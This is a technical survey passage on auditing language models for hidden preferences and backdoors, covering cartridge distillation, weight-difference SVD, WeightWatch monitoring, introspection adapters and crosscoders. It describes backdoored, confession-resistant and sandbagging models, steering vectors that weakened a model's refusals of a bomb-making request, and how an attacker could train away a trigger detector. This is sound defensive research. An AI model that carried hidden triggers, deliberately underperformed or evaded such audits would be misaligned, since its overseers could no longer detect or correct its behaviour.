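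The method also worked without the base model, using a reference model given a safety prompt. This helps an auditor who can't identify the base model, but the difference will then include everything else that separates the suspect model from the reference.

### Distill to Detect

Logit amplification exaggerates the whole difference between two models. Distill to Detect (Talaei et al.) first makes a copy of the suspect model that is too limited to reproduce all of that difference. The copy is meant to keep the hidden bias and lose whatever conceals it.

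They tested it on the Fanta model described at the start and on a similar model whose hidden behaviour came from the instruction "If asked what your favorite animal is, always answer owl." For both models, the unrelated training text was number sequences.

During this training, the model at first named its favourite only when asked directly, and later began mentioning it elsewhere. Talaei and colleagues call the interval between these stages the stealth window. They took the owl model from step 24 and the Fanta model from step 36, when the bias could already affect the probabilities behind answers to unrelated questions.

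The auditor then proceeds as follows:

1. Take the base model and keep its weights fixed.
2. Attach a cartridge, a small set of trainable vectors that acts like a few extra tokens before the prompt.
3. Train the cartridge on 5,000 ordinary instructions so that the base model's next-token probabilities match the suspect model's.
4. Give the base model with its cartridge to an automated auditor.

A cartridge supplies attention with additional keys and values at every layer. Attention compares a token's query vector with the key vectors of earlier tokens to determine how much of each earlier token's value vector the token receives. Cartridges holding 16 tokens' worth of keys and values worked best.

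Training minimises

L(φ) = 𝔼ₓ[KL(π_suspect(·|x) ‖ π_φ(·|x))],

where φ is the cartridge, π_φ gives the next-token probabilities of the base model with the cartridge attached, and the average is over the training prompts x. KL divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities match and grows as they move apart. Nothing in the loss refers to drinks, animals or preferences.

### Why a limited copy might amplify the bias

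Let Δ(y, x) be the change that fine-tuning made to the log-probability of token y after prompt x. These changes form a large table with a row for each token and a column for each prompt. When the changes are small, the KL divergence is approximately half the squared error in copying the table, with each token weighted by its probability in the base model.

If the copy can represent only k patterns, its best approximation keeps the k largest components of the weighted table. This is the same kind of low-rank approximation that PCA makes to a set of activation differences, but without first subtracting the average. A bias that spreads equally to every prompt therefore counts in full.

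The theorem splits Δ into a bias, which it assumes occupies the largest components, and a scattered residual. It compares the average push towards the biased tokens on unrelated prompts before and after the approximation. The ratio of the push after to the push before exceeds 1 only if the discarded part of the residual was pushing against those tokens.

For example, suppose the bias adds 0.5 to the log-probability of "Fanta" on unrelated prompts and the residual subtracts 0.4. The suspect model's net increase is then only 0.1. A copy that kept all of the bias but only a quarter of the residual would have a net increase of 0.4, four times as much, while a perfect copy would have the same 0.1 increase as the suspect model.

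The theory therefore predicts that amplification is strongest at an intermediate size, because a tiny cartridge can't hold the bias and a large one also learns what conceals it. Among cartridges of 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 tokens, amplification did peak at 16.

The main weakness is the assumption that the bias dominates. An auditor cannot check this without already knowing the bias. If harmless changes in tone or format are more consistent across prompts than the bias is, the cartridge will copy those changes first. PCA had the same ranking problem with harmless drift.

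In the owl model, the top eight components contained 86% of the push towards owl-related tokens but only 51% of the total variation, which supports the claim that the bias was concentrated. This result does not show amplification, because these components contained less than the full push. Discarding the remaining variation may have made the bias visible by removing what masked it, but the measurement does not establish this.

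### Detection rates

The table gives the share of 30 sessions in which each automated auditor named the correct preference.

| Model given to the auditor | Owl, Petri | Owl, AuditBench Investigator | Fanta, Petri | Fanta, AuditBench Investigator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspect model | 37% | 13% | 33% | 17% |
| Copy using a cartridge | 70% | 30% | 100% | 67% |
| Copy using LoRA | 10% | 6% | 47% | 20% |
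| Copy using the full model | 17% | 11% | 47% | 40% |

The Fanta results are clear, but the AuditBench Investigator's improvement on owls, from about four sessions to nine, could easily be due to chance.

The LoRA and full-model copies failed even though they had learned the preference. When asked directly, they named Fanta 70% and 74% of the time, respectively, compared with 50% for the suspect model and 80% for the cartridge copy. Talaei and colleagues argue that these larger copies also learned to keep the preference out of unrelated answers.

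Petri's success rate on Fanta stayed between 33% and 47% as the LoRA rank varied from 1 to 256. If limiting size were enough, one of the lowest ranks should have done much better, so something about the cartridge itself must also matter.

### When the cartridge matches the way the bias went in

The likely reason is that the bias began as an instruction placed before the prompt. A transformer uses such an instruction through the keys and values of the instruction's tokens, and a cartridge supplies keys and values. Talaei and colleagues show that a cartridge at least as long as the instruction could reproduce the instruction's keys and values. If the suspect model had learned to imitate the instructed model perfectly, this cartridge would have zero loss. LoRA changes weights, so it has no such ready-made solution.

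This also suggests another explanation for the amplification. The suspect models came from early in training, when they had only partly absorbed the instruction, so a cartridge that moved towards the original instruction could end up with a stronger bias than the model it was copying, even without any masking residual.

The cartridge does not need to reproduce the instruction exactly. One test replaced the short instruction with a 272-token description of an owl that never used the word "owl". Although the description was 17 times as long as the cartridge, Petri's success rate rose from 27% to 97%. But this instruction also went in through keys and values, so the test does not show how the method would perform on a bias from another source.

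Every suspect model in the study acquired its bias by imitating a copy that had been instructed to show it. The study did not test ordinary fine-tuning on example answers, data poisoning or direct edits to the weights. The researchers warn that some of these methods may spread a bias over many components and weaken the amplification. They also tested only favourite animals and drinks, which can be named in a single word, and left political framing and demographic stereotypes to future work.

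### Whether clean models would cause false alarms

Petri was told that the model had a planted preference, which could lead it to report one even where none existed. In about 25% of sessions across the owl and Fanta models, it reported a bias in favour of nuclear energy, which nobody had planted. In about 60% of those sessions, this was its only conclusion.

Before amplification, the correct answers appeared in only 33% to 37% of sessions, so an auditor who did not know the answer would have had little reason to choose Fanta over nuclear energy. An answer that recurs in 70% or 100% of sessions stands out much more. Talaei and colleagues rightly reject flagging a model after a single positive session. If each session had an independent 25% chance of a false finding, 30 sessions would almost certainly produce at least one.

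They do not report results for a harmlessly fine-tuned model, so the rate of false alarms is unknown. The cartridge would still copy the largest consistent change, and an auditor expecting a preference might mistake a new tone or habit for one. Trying five cartridge sizes and keeping the strongest result, as they suggest, creates more chances for a false alarm. Running several harmless fine-tunes through all five sizes would show how often the auditor settles on the same false answer.

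Kane and colleagues did use clean controls for limited-parameter fine-tuning, which also relies on restricting what a model can learn. They compared seven AuditBench models with Qwen3-14B, from which those models were fine-tuned. The two kinds of model were easiest to tell apart when training could change only 10% to 20% of the LoRA parameters. Neither kind learned the behaviour when too few parameters were trainable, and the controls learned it as well as the AuditBench models when all of them were.

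The training examples only had to be related to the hidden behaviour. For instance, for a model that was sceptical of AI regulation, the examples dismissed safety checks and argued for releasing powerful models quickly. The method therefore depends less on an accurate guess at the behaviour.

### Other instructions, models and training

Further tests of Distill to Detect varied the instruction's wording, the model family and the later training. When short descriptions replaced the words "owl" and "Fanta", Petri found both biases in every session with a cartridge copy, compared with 20% and 30% of sessions with the suspect models and about 27% with LoRA and full-model copies.

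The researchers also trained an owl model further on school mathematics, which raised its test score from 68.5% to 78.5%. It still named owls in 92% of its answers to direct questions, and Petri identified the bias in 28 of 30 sessions with a cartridge copy. A hidden preference can survive some unrelated training and remain detectable. The cartridge's success rate before the mathematics training was 100%, compared with 70% in the main owl experiment, so the rate varies between experiments on the same bias.

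Results were weaker on Qwen3-4B. The cartridge raised Petri's success rate from 12% to 40% for owls and from 8% to 47% for Fanta, so most sessions still missed the bias. When asked directly, the Qwen copy named Fanta less often than the suspect model did (72% compared with 82%). The cartridge made the preference easier to find through open questioning but did not make it stronger in answers to direct questions.

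### Searching without a base model

An auditor with only the suspect model can try pushing its activations in different directions to see what else it does. Mack and Turner (2024), in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, introduced a way to find such directions without choosing a behaviour beforehand. They add a vector θ of fixed length R at an early layer and train it to change a later layer as much as possible. For one prompt, a typical version maximises

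Σₜ ‖Zₜ(θ) − Zₜ(0)‖², with ‖θ‖ = R,

where Zₜ(θ) is the later layer's activation at token t with the vector added, and Zₜ(0) is the activation without it. A very short vector does nothing and a very long one produces gibberish, but at intermediate lengths the model often gave fluent and unexpected answers. Random vectors of the same length usually only reworded the normal answer, if they changed it at all.

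Starting from different random values gives different vectors. Mack and Turner trained 32 perpendicular vectors on a single request for bomb-making instructions, which Qwen-14B-Chat normally refuses. Most only rephrased the refusal. They examined four that did more. Two made the model treat the request as part of a fantasy game, and the other two weakened its refusals more generally. In a smaller Qwen model, the method uncovered planted backdoors using one arithmetic prompt without the trigger.

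This shows that a search can reach a hidden behaviour without an on-topic prompt. But the vectors can also bring out anything the model learned before fine-tuning. One of the fantasy vectors made the model answer questions about taming cats and finding diamonds as if they were about Minecraft, which is not evidence of a hidden change. Without a base model to compare against, the auditor has to judge which behaviours are suspicious.

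Later work found further limits. *I found >800 orthogonal "write code" steering vectors* (2024) reports that many perpendicular vectors can produce almost the same behaviour, so making vectors perpendicular does not guarantee different behaviours. *Unsupervised Discovery of Steering Vectors* trained 20 LoRA adapters to make a Qwen model's answers differ from its usual ones. Only five adapters corresponded closely to a single vector, and the clearest three made the model ask follow-up questions, preach or show empathy.

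Mack and Turner also report null results on subtler backdoors. An alternative calculation needed less compute because it used the directions of greatest curvature in the objective instead of training each vector, but it produced nothing interesting at any vector length. One commenter on *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models* liked the idea but had not seen people use the method much in practice.

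## Analysing the difference in weights

The methods described so far all need text that brings out the change, whether on-topic prompts or unrelated text onto which the change leaks. The weights do not have this requirement. If W_base is a matrix in the base model and W_suspect is the same matrix in the suspect model, the difference

ΔW = W_suspect − W_base

contains everything that fine-tuning did to that matrix, even if nobody ever asks the model about soft drinks. Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, points out that a test reveals a backdoor's effect only if an input meets its condition, whereas the weights that produce the effect are part of the model regardless.

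The difficulty is interpretation. A model has many such matrices, each with millions of entries, and harmless training changes them too.

### Singular value decomposition

Singular value decomposition (SVD) writes any matrix as a sum of simple components:

ΔW = σ₁y₁z₁ᵀ + σ₂y₂z₂ᵀ + …

Each zᵢ is an input direction and each yᵢ an output direction, all of length one. The input directions are perpendicular to one another, as are the output directions. The singular value σᵢ (unrelated to the noise level σ in the running example) measures how strongly the matrix converts zᵢ into yᵢ, and the singular values are ordered from largest to smallest. When the matrix multiplies an activation h, each component adds σᵢ(zᵢ·h)yᵢ to the output.

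For example, ΔW might have the rows (12, 4) and (11, 12). Multiplying it by (0.8, 0.6) gives (12, 16), which is 20 times (0.6, 0.8). Multiplying it by (0.6, −0.8) gives (4, −3), which is 5 times (0.8, −0.6). The singular values are therefore 20 and 5. Keeping only the first component gives a simpler matrix with the rows (9.6, 7.2) and (12.8, 9.6).

The stable rank measures how many components matter:

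stable rank = (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁².

In the example, the stable rank is 425/400, or about 1.06, because one singular value is much larger than the rest. A matrix with ten equal singular values and no others would have a stable rank of 10.

SVD of ΔW is closely related to PCA. If the activations entering the matrix varied equally in every direction, the output directions yᵢ would be the principal components of the change in its output. But the singular values do not depend on the auditor's prompts. Cutting the share of on-topic prompts from 2% to 0.2% makes a topic-specific shift much harder to find with PCA, but does not change ΔW.

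Like PCA, SVD ranks components by size, so harmless changes may rank above the hidden behaviour. An auditor also cannot tell from the weights alone whether a component is active on every prompt or only on one topic. That requires either activations or a way to translate components into words.

### Monitoring activations with WeightWatch

WeightWatch, a method from Zhong and Raghunathan, takes its directions from the weights and then measures activations along them during ordinary use:

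1. In each layer, calculate ΔW for the two matrices that write to the residual stream, one in the attention block and one in the feed-forward block.
2. Decompose each ΔW and keep the output directions of its 20 largest components, which gives 40 directions per layer.
3. Run the suspect model on ordinary conversations. For each direction, record the lowest and highest cosine similarity with any token's activation.
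4. Flag a new conversation if any token falls outside the recorded range for any direction, then widen the range to include it.

False alarms become rarer as more conversations widen the ranges. The latest of n similar conversations has a 1/n chance of setting a new maximum for a given direction and a 1/n chance of setting a new minimum. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most about 2t/n. A 32-layer model has 1,280 directions, so this bound falls below 1% only after about 256,000 conversations. The actual rate can be much lower, because one unusual conversation may fall outside several ranges at once.

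Zhong and Raghunathan tested the method on models that comply with harmful requests when the prompt contains a trigger. They set the ranges using WildChat and UltraChat conversations.

| How the model acquired the backdoor | Models | Triggered answers flagged | Ordinary conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, four kinds of trigger | 4 | 100% | 0.2–0.4% |
| LoRA, several triggers in one model | 1 | 67% | 0.2% |
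| Full fine-tuning, three kinds of trigger | 45 | 93–100% | 0.6% |
| Poisoned human-feedback training | 5 | 99.8% | 0.7% |

The weakest result came from a model whose triggers included "2024" and "OpenAI". These are common in ordinary conversations, so the recorded ranges probably already covered their effects. Detection was much better when the researchers repeated the test with other trigger words.

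The last row includes the model on which PCA failed when only ten prompts contained the trigger. A single direction from an early attention block cleanly separated that model's triggered prompts from the others, whether or not the others were harmful. It was the twelfth-largest direction in its matrix, so an auditor who looked at only the first few would have missed it.

A fixed trigger string is easier to detect than a subject, because a question about a subject can take any form. Detecting what a model was trained to forget is therefore closer to the auditor's problem. WeightWatch flagged 91% of answers to questions about Harry Potter in a model trained to forget the books, and 95% of answers on harmful subjects in a model trained to produce nonsense about them. It flagged only 36% in Zephyr-RMU, a model trained to forget hazardous biology and cybersecurity. False alarms on ordinary conversations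 reached 1.8%.

The directions also affect behaviour. Zhong and Raghunathan changed Zephyr-RMU's activations along these directions and restored 77% of its original score on hazardous biology and 39% on cybersecurity. So the directions contained information about the forgotten subjects even in the model where the monitor missed most of the questions.

An auditor without the base model could decompose the suspect model's own weights instead of the difference. Detection was perfect on some models and almost nonexistent on others.

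### What turned up in released models

The same directions can support an open-ended search. Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through three released chat models, OLMo 7B, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each direction, they collected the ten conversations with the highest cosine similarity and the ten with the lowest, and had a language model summarise in at most ten words what they had in common.

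Qwen had 26 directions whose summaries mentioned emojis, compared with one in OLMo and two in Llama. Qwen also had six directions about politics, mostly Chinese political essays, while the others had none. Llama had the most directions about mathematics. All three models had a few directions about writing prompts for Midjourney, an image generator, which the researchers had not expected.

They then checked some of these leads against the models' behaviour. On 50 prompts where emoji would be appropriate, Qwen used them in 50% of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. OLMo's training data is public, and about 0.1% of the sampled examples were about Midjourney, so even a subject that is rare in the fine-tuning data can produce a recognisable direction. By contrast, political content made up 2% to 4% of OLMo's data but appeared in none of the summaries.

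An auditor would have to pick such leads out of about 1,000 to 1,200 summaries per model, roughly half to two-thirds of which contained the word "multilingual". The emoji finding also came from comparing three models. An auditor with only one suspect model might not have found 26 summaries about emojis unusual.

The search still needs the hidden topic to come up in the conversations. If one conversation in 10,000 is on-topic, a million contain about 100, easily enough to fill a list of ten. A secret string that nobody types will never appear, however clearly the weights encode it. Similarly, once the auditor has set the ranges, monitoring can flag a behaviour only when a user triggers it. The topic also needs to be absent while the auditor is setting the ranges, because on-topic conversations may widen them enough to hide later ones.

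### Reading the weights without running the suspect model

Translating the directions into words makes conversations unnecessary. Bulut's method applies the logit lens to the change in the weights and lists the most affected tokens on a single page. The page then goes to a language model, along with a description of what the fine-tuning was supposed to do.

Bulut fine-tuned Gemma 3 270M, a very small model, to write code. When a prompt contained a trigger, the backdoored versions replaced web addresses ending in ".test" with ones ending in ".invalid". One page showed that the change in the weights favoured "invalid" where the model was about to write "test". This happened in none of 22 clean fine-tunes. The reader flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and described the change correctly in all 40. It also flagged 7 of 320 clean models.

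The reader found none of the backdoors in 48 LoRA adapters. Running both models on six ordinary tasks and listing the tokens the suspect model favoured gave better evidence. With that list, the same reader flagged 46 of the 47 full fine-tunes and 41 of the 48 adapters. These backdoors evidently leaked into ordinary outputs. A behaviour that leaked less would be a fairer test of what the weights add.

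An auditor who keeps only the largest components can also lose most of the change in weights. In three of the full fine-tunes Bulut measured, the top 16 components typically held 15% to 19% of the squared size of the change in a feed-forward output matrix. The page therefore also includes a table based on the whole change in the last feed-forward block.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* looks for the trigger instead of the effect, by measuring how strongly the change in the early layers acts on each token. The raw scores are nearly useless because all fine-tunes of a base model tend to amplify the same directions. Scores from two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78. The method therefore converts each token's score into a z-score relative to several clean fine-tunes. For a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", "ledger" ranked first out of 49,152 tokens.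 The top token was part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors on two small models.

These tests used fixed phrases, so they do not show whether the method could find a subject, which may involve hundreds of different words. An attacker who knew the method could also defeat it without weakening the backdoor, by penalising the score during training. Restoring every scanned weight to its original value left the backdoor working 97% of the time, which suggests that the method had found a trace of the trigger but not the mechanism behind it.

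Other methods give each model a single score. *Weight Space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* flags adapters whose singular values have an unusual distribution, for example because a few of them dominate. This can help screen thousands of adapters, but it does not reveal the topic of a hidden behaviour. It may also work less well on larger models. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* cites a study in which such detection fell from perfect at 1.5 billion parameters to an AUROC of 0.65 at 7 billion.

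*Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adapted WeightWatch's decomposition to score models on whether fine-tuning had taught them to comply with harmful requests. Its AUROC was only 0.57 to 0.66, while scoring by the overall size of the weight change gave 0.64 to 0.74. The adapted version analysed different matrices from WeightWatch and never ran the model, so this result does not test WeightWatch as a monitor. The paper's own method reached 0.91 to 1.00 by comparing the suspect model's ΔW with those of known harmful and harmless fine-tunes. That requires examples of the behaviour, which an auditor who does not know what to look for cannot provide.

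### Keeping one component and asking the model

Rank truncation, the other method in *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, uses SVD to change the suspect model rather than interpret it. The auditor replaces each ΔW with its largest component, σ₁y₁z₁ᵀ, adds these components to the base model and asks the simplified model about itself.

The idea came from the AuditBench models. In one adapter that the researchers examined closely, most matrices had a stable rank between 1 and 2. The researchers suggested that the largest component might contain the hidden behaviour and the smaller ones the later training against confession, and that discarding the smaller ones would therefore make the model more forthcoming.

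They asked each simplified model 15 general questions, such as what quirk it suspected it had but would normally not mention. They then gave the answers to a language model, which made ten guesses about the quirk. One test model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. Its full version answered that it sometimes hedged too much, while its simplified version answered that it might be too agreeable towards people with certain professional affiliations.

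The success rate was 85% to 98% on models trained on synthetic documents that described the behaviour, but only 18% to 38% on models trained on transcripts that demonstrated it. Ordinary questioning does about as well on the transcript models. The AuditBench models trained on documents, where this method does best, are easier to audit in general.

The explanation based on separate components is unproved. Singular components are perpendicular, but training does not necessarily store two behaviours in perpendicular directions or give the hidden one the larger singular value. If two behaviours had equally large singular values, the decomposition could return any mixture of them, as PCA can with two equally large shifts.

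The difference between the two kinds of model also has a simpler explanation. Before the training against confession, the document models admitted their behaviour 59% of the time and the transcript models 10.5% of the time. Even if truncation completely undid that training, the transcript models would still confess much less often. Truncation also makes ΔW smaller overall, which might weaken the effect of the training against confession without separating it from the rest of ΔW. Shrinking the full ΔW to the same size, or keeping only the second component, would help test this.

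A small test on an open copy of the model with 52 reward-model biases suggests that one component is not always enough. The copy's matrices had much higher stable ranks. The auditor identified none of the biases with one component per matrix, and three with either two or three components. It made only ten guesses, so it could have identified at most ten. It also suspected that the biases had something to do with reward models, but only with three components. An auditor could therefore try several ranks, though each one adds more guesses to check.

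All the AuditBench models were fine-tuned with LoRA. In a full fine-tune like Bulut's, where even 16 components held less than a fifth of the change in weights, keeping only one would discard nearly all of it.

### Training a model to describe its own change

Researchers can also train a model to answer questions about its fine-tuning. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, call their version Diff Interpretation Tuning. They first make many fine-tuned models from one base model, each with a known change. They then train a single LoRA adapter that, when attached to any of these models, makes it describe its own change. For n models, training minimises

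−(1/n) Σᵢ log P(dᵢ | q; Mᵢ + A),

where Mᵢ + A is the i-th model with the adapter attached, q is a question such as "What topic were you trained on?" and dᵢ is the correct answer. Only the adapter A changes. The auditor later attaches it to a suspect model made from the same base and asks the same question.

In the main experiment, each fine-tuned model had a favourite topic that it mentioned only after a secret code. One brought up basketball if the prompt began with "Your SEP code is 432" and any further digits. The researchers trained the adapter on 4,660 of these models and tested it on 100 others with new topics. A grader scored the answers against the true topics from 1 to 5. For Qwen3-4B, the average score was 4.76 with the adapter, 1.21 when the researchers asked the model directly, and 1.38 when another language model guessed the topic from the fine-tuned model's answers to 20 ordinary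 questions.

The auditor needs neither the code nor a prompt on the hidden topic. The adapter also worked when the trigger was an invisible character absent from its training data, with an average of at least 4.58. It also worked on higher-rank LoRA changes, and somewhat less well on full fine-tunes of Qwen3-4B.

But it had learned to report only one kind of change. Goel and colleagues trained a second adapter on 8,760 models that had each learned about an invented news event, and asked it for the headline. Neither adapter could do the other's task:

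| Qwen3-4B | Models with a hidden topic | Models with a news event |
|---|---|---|
| Topic adapter | 4.76 | 1.25 |
| News adapter | 1.22 | 4.22 |
| No adapter | 1.21 | 1.00 |

Goel and colleagues also trained adapters to report the secret code instead of the topic. These adapters got 0 out of 100 right for each of five base models, no better than guessing. They suggest that a trigger may be harder to report than a behaviour because the model would have to work backwards from the computation that recognises the trigger, whereas to report a behaviour it only has to produce some version of that behaviour.

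### Introspection adapters

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) extended this approach to larger models and a wider range of changes. They built 682 fine-tuned models in eight categories, mostly from Llama 3.3 70B. Some had a constant quirk, such as mentioning tidal pools in any context, some misbehaved only after a trigger, and others gave bad advice on a single subject, such as fire safety. Their main adapter used six of the categories.

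The researchers trained the adapter in two stages. They first taught it to produce correct descriptions, as in Goel and colleagues' method. They then collected its reports on models it had not yet seen, had a language model grade them, and trained the adapter to prefer accurate reports to inaccurate ones. The second stage raised the share of correct reports, especially on AuditBench.

With the adapter as a tool, the AuditBench investigator named the hidden behaviour in 59% of its attempts, compared with 53% for the next best tool. The adapter produced at least one correct description for 50 of the 56 models. Further tests used models even less like those in its training:

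- Nine models answered harmful requests written in a cipher. From the adapter's reports, a summariser identified the missing refusals in seven of them at least once, but the reports never mentioned the cipher.
- The model with 52 biases admitted to 16 of them with the adapter and two without it. It never stated the aim that connected them, which was to earn high scores from reward models.
- Two models from the UK AI Security Institute deliberately did badly on tests of their abilities. With the adapter, they claimed some such behaviour in 33% of their answers, but so did AuditBench models without it in 15.8% of theirs. The reports did not correctly describe when the two models underperformed.

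The adapter can sometimes reveal a behaviour that the base model already had, which no comparison between the base and fine-tuned models could detect. Shenoy and colleagues used each of two AuditBench models as the starting point for a new set of fine-tunes. They trained an adapter on these fine-tunes without teaching it to report the original behaviour. The adapter still reported it in 8% to 10% of answers, compared with 22% to 26% when the behaviour was added after the adapter's training.

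On Qwen3-14B, a rank-one adapter in a single layer achieved 69% of the full adapter's performance. This suggests that the models already contain much of the necessary information in an accessible form and that the adapter mainly gets them to output it. It remains unclear whether such adapters respond to the change in the weights itself or only to its effects on the activations.

### False reports and unfamiliar changes

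An introspection adapter learns to always report a behaviour. Shenoy and colleagues found that a model with the adapter tended to claim one of the behaviours from the adapter's training even when it had none of them. The problem was worst on the original model, which had no fine-tuning.

*Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* tested the adapters on seven hidden behaviours in fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-14B. The share of correct reports ranged from zero to 100%, depending on the behaviour and how the model had learned it. Where the adapter failed completely, over 95% of its reports described some wrong behaviour, so an auditor would usually have received a confident but wrong answer. The paper's alternative, training a separate adapter for each suspect model, detected all seven behaviours and roughly halved the rate of false reports, but it requires the suspect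 model's fine-tuning data.

More varied training helps only up to a point. Shenoy and colleagues trained adapters for Qwen3-14B on between one and seven categories. Correct reports on new models from the training categories rose from 20.5% to 64.4%. On AuditBench, they rose from 1.9% to 10% with five categories, and adding more categories brought no further improvement. The choice of categories also mattered. For Llama 3.3 70B, adding the harmless role-playing models to the training reduced correct reports on one group of misaligned AuditBench models from an average of 40.5% to 25.6%, perhaps because it biased the adapter towards reporting harmless behaviour.

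*LoRAcles* (2026) fine-tunes LoRA adapters on small sets of ordinary documents, then trains a language model to take an adapter's weights as input and answer questions about the documents. This makes training data much easier to produce because nobody has to invent hidden behaviours, so the researchers could train on up to 100,000 adapters. The resulting models did better on AuditBench than earlier tools and had some success at describing triggers based on meaning, such as a topic. However, they are prone to false reports and describe only the most prominent changes, which limits their use beyond narrow fine-tunes.

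## Comparing sparse features and answers

Methods that rank components by size bring out the largest changes first, whether they analyse activations or weights. A sparse dictionary splits a change into thousands of pieces, each present in only a small share of the text, so it is suited to finding changes tied to a topic that rarely comes up. Training a dictionary takes a lot of text and computing time. Comparing the two models' answers takes much less of both and needs no access to activations, but it can reveal only differences that appear in those answers.

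### Why sparsity helps with a rare topic

Training a sparse autoencoder minimizes its squared reconstruction error while limiting how many dictionary directions each vector can use. PCA also finds directions that reconstruct the data well, but without that limit, nothing in its objective keeps topics apart.

Suppose fine-tuning produced two equally common shifts of 10σ along perpendicular directions a and b, and each prompt shows at most one of them. PCA may return the mixtures (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2, because together they reconstruct the shifts just as well as a and b do. If a dictionary can use only one direction per prompt, a and b still reconstruct each shift completely, but either mixture misses half of the shift's squared length, or 50σ².

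Dictionary directions also don't have to be perpendicular, so a dictionary can represent a rare shift with a single direction even when the shift partly overlaps with common harmless drift. PCA has to split such a shift between the component for the drift and a later one.

A sparse dictionary still needs a lot of data. In the running example, a direction equal to v would reduce the total squared error by about 2,000σ² (100σ² on each of 20 prompts), while a direction that copied the noise of one off-topic prompt would reduce it by about 4,096σ². With 1,000 entries, the dictionary could store every prompt separately and learn nothing about what any of them have in common. The larger studies below therefore train on 100 to 200 million tokens of general text. How often a change appears still matters at that scale, but a rare change only has to be useful enough to get one of about 100,000 entries,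 rather than one of the first few principal components.

### Crosscoders

A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once. It reads both models' activations on the same text and calculates one set of feature strengths, fⱼ(x), most of which are zero. It then reconstructs each model's activation with that model's own version of every direction. Apart from a constant vector for each model,

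hᵇᵃˢᵉ(x) ≈ Σⱼ fⱼ(x)·dⱼᵇᵃˢᵉ and hˢᵘˢ(x) ≈ Σⱼ fⱼ(x)·dⱼˢᵘˢ.

If a feature helps to reconstruct only the suspect model, its direction in the base model should shrink towards zero. The usual test for a new feature therefore compares the two lengths:

Δⱼ = ½ [1 + (‖dⱼˢᵘˢ‖ − ‖dⱼᵇᵃˢᵉ‖) / max(‖dⱼˢᵘˢ‖, ‖dⱼᵇᵃˢᵉ‖)].

A value of 1 means the feature has no direction in the base model, 0 means it has none in the suspect model, and 0.5 means its directions in the two models are equally long. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) treated features above 0.9 as possibly new. They compared Gemma 2 2B before and after chat training and found that this test was often wrong with the original type of crosscoder.

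### Features that only look new

The original crosscoder keeps features sparse through an L1 penalty, which is proportional to fⱼ(x)(‖dⱼᵇᵃˢᵉ‖ + ‖dⱼˢᵘˢ‖). Minder and colleagues identified two ways this penalty can make an old feature look new.

Complete shrinkage occurs when the penalty removes a direction that the base model uses. Suppose a feature is active with strength 1 and contributes a vector of length b to the base model's activation. If the crosscoder's direction for that feature in the base model has length t, the squared error is (b − t)² and the penalty is λt, where λ sets the penalty's strength. Their sum is smallest at t = b − λ/2, or at t = 0 if b is below λ/2. A feature that is weak in the base model can therefore appear absent from it.

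In latent decoupling, the base model has the concept, but the crosscoder uses other dictionary entries to reconstruct it in that model. The dictionary might contain a separate copy of the concept for each model instead of one shared entry. The L1 penalty is the same either way, so training does not favour merging the copies. Researchers found such pairs that pointed in exactly the same direction.

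To detect both problems, they developed latent scaling. For each apparently new feature, it finds the multiple β of the suspect model's direction that best fits the base model's activations, by minimising

Σₓ ‖β·fⱼ(x)·dⱼˢᵘˢ − hᵇᵃˢᵉ(x)‖².

It then does the same for the suspect model and divides the base model's β by the suspect's. A ratio near 0 supports the claim that the feature is new, while a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both models. Repeating the calculation separately on the crosscoder's reconstruction and error identifies the cause, because a feature lost through shrinkage appears in the error and a decoupled one appears in the reconstruction.

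Most of the 3,176 apparently new features in the L1 crosscoder failed these checks. Enforcing sparsity with BatchTopK instead largely solved the problem. BatchTopK keeps a fixed number of the strongest features across each batch of text and does not penalise the length of a direction, which removes the cause of shrinkage. It also discourages decoupling, because two copies of one concept take up two of the limited places. The BatchTopK crosscoder found more features that were genuinely specific to the chat model, including ones for false information, personal questions and several kinds of refusal.

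A hidden behaviour may not need a new feature, though. Llama already represented Fanta before anyone trained it to prefer the drink. Fine-tuning could strengthen that representation when the subject is soft drinks, and an auditor who read only the new features would miss the change.

### Dictionaries trained on differences

An auditor can avoid having to decide which features are new by training a sparse autoencoder directly on the activation differences, δ(x). Whatever the two models share cancels before training, so the whole dictionary describes changes, including changes in how strongly the model uses an old concept. The dictionary still includes harmless changes, and the method works only if one model's activations can be subtracted from the other's.

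Jacob and Santiago tried this in a two-week project on the same pair of Gemma models, with about 18,000 dictionary entries. To choose which entries to examine, they looked for tokens where the two models' next-token probabilities differed sharply. They then calculated which direction, when added to the base model, would most quickly bring its probabilities closer to the chat model's.

For one inappropriate request, the base model gave a 99% probability to a quotation mark at the point where the chat model's answer continued with "you". Adding the selected direction made the base model predict "you" with 90% probability and halved the KL divergence between the models.

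Another feature seemed to suppress the word "concerns". In a hybrid of the two models, 42% of 1,000 continuations of a greeting offered help with questions "or concerns", and adding the feature's direction reduced this to 2%. Fine-tuning can therefore stop a model from saying something, which an auditor looking only for added content could overlook. Jacob and Santiago call their findings preliminary. They found two of their clearest features, for role-play and uncertainty, using prompts written to bring out those behaviours, so that part of the search was not blind.

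### Predicting side effects with MNEME

Kassem, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving Your MNEME*, used crosscoders to predict unintended effects of fine-tuning without its training data. Their method, MNEME, has four steps:

1. Train a BatchTopK crosscoder on about 200 million tokens of general text or conversations.
2. Determine which features fine-tuning strengthened or weakened, using latent scaling or the lengths of the directions.
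3. Have a language model describe each feature from the texts that activate it most.
4. Group the descriptions under short labels, such as "chemistry" or "religion".

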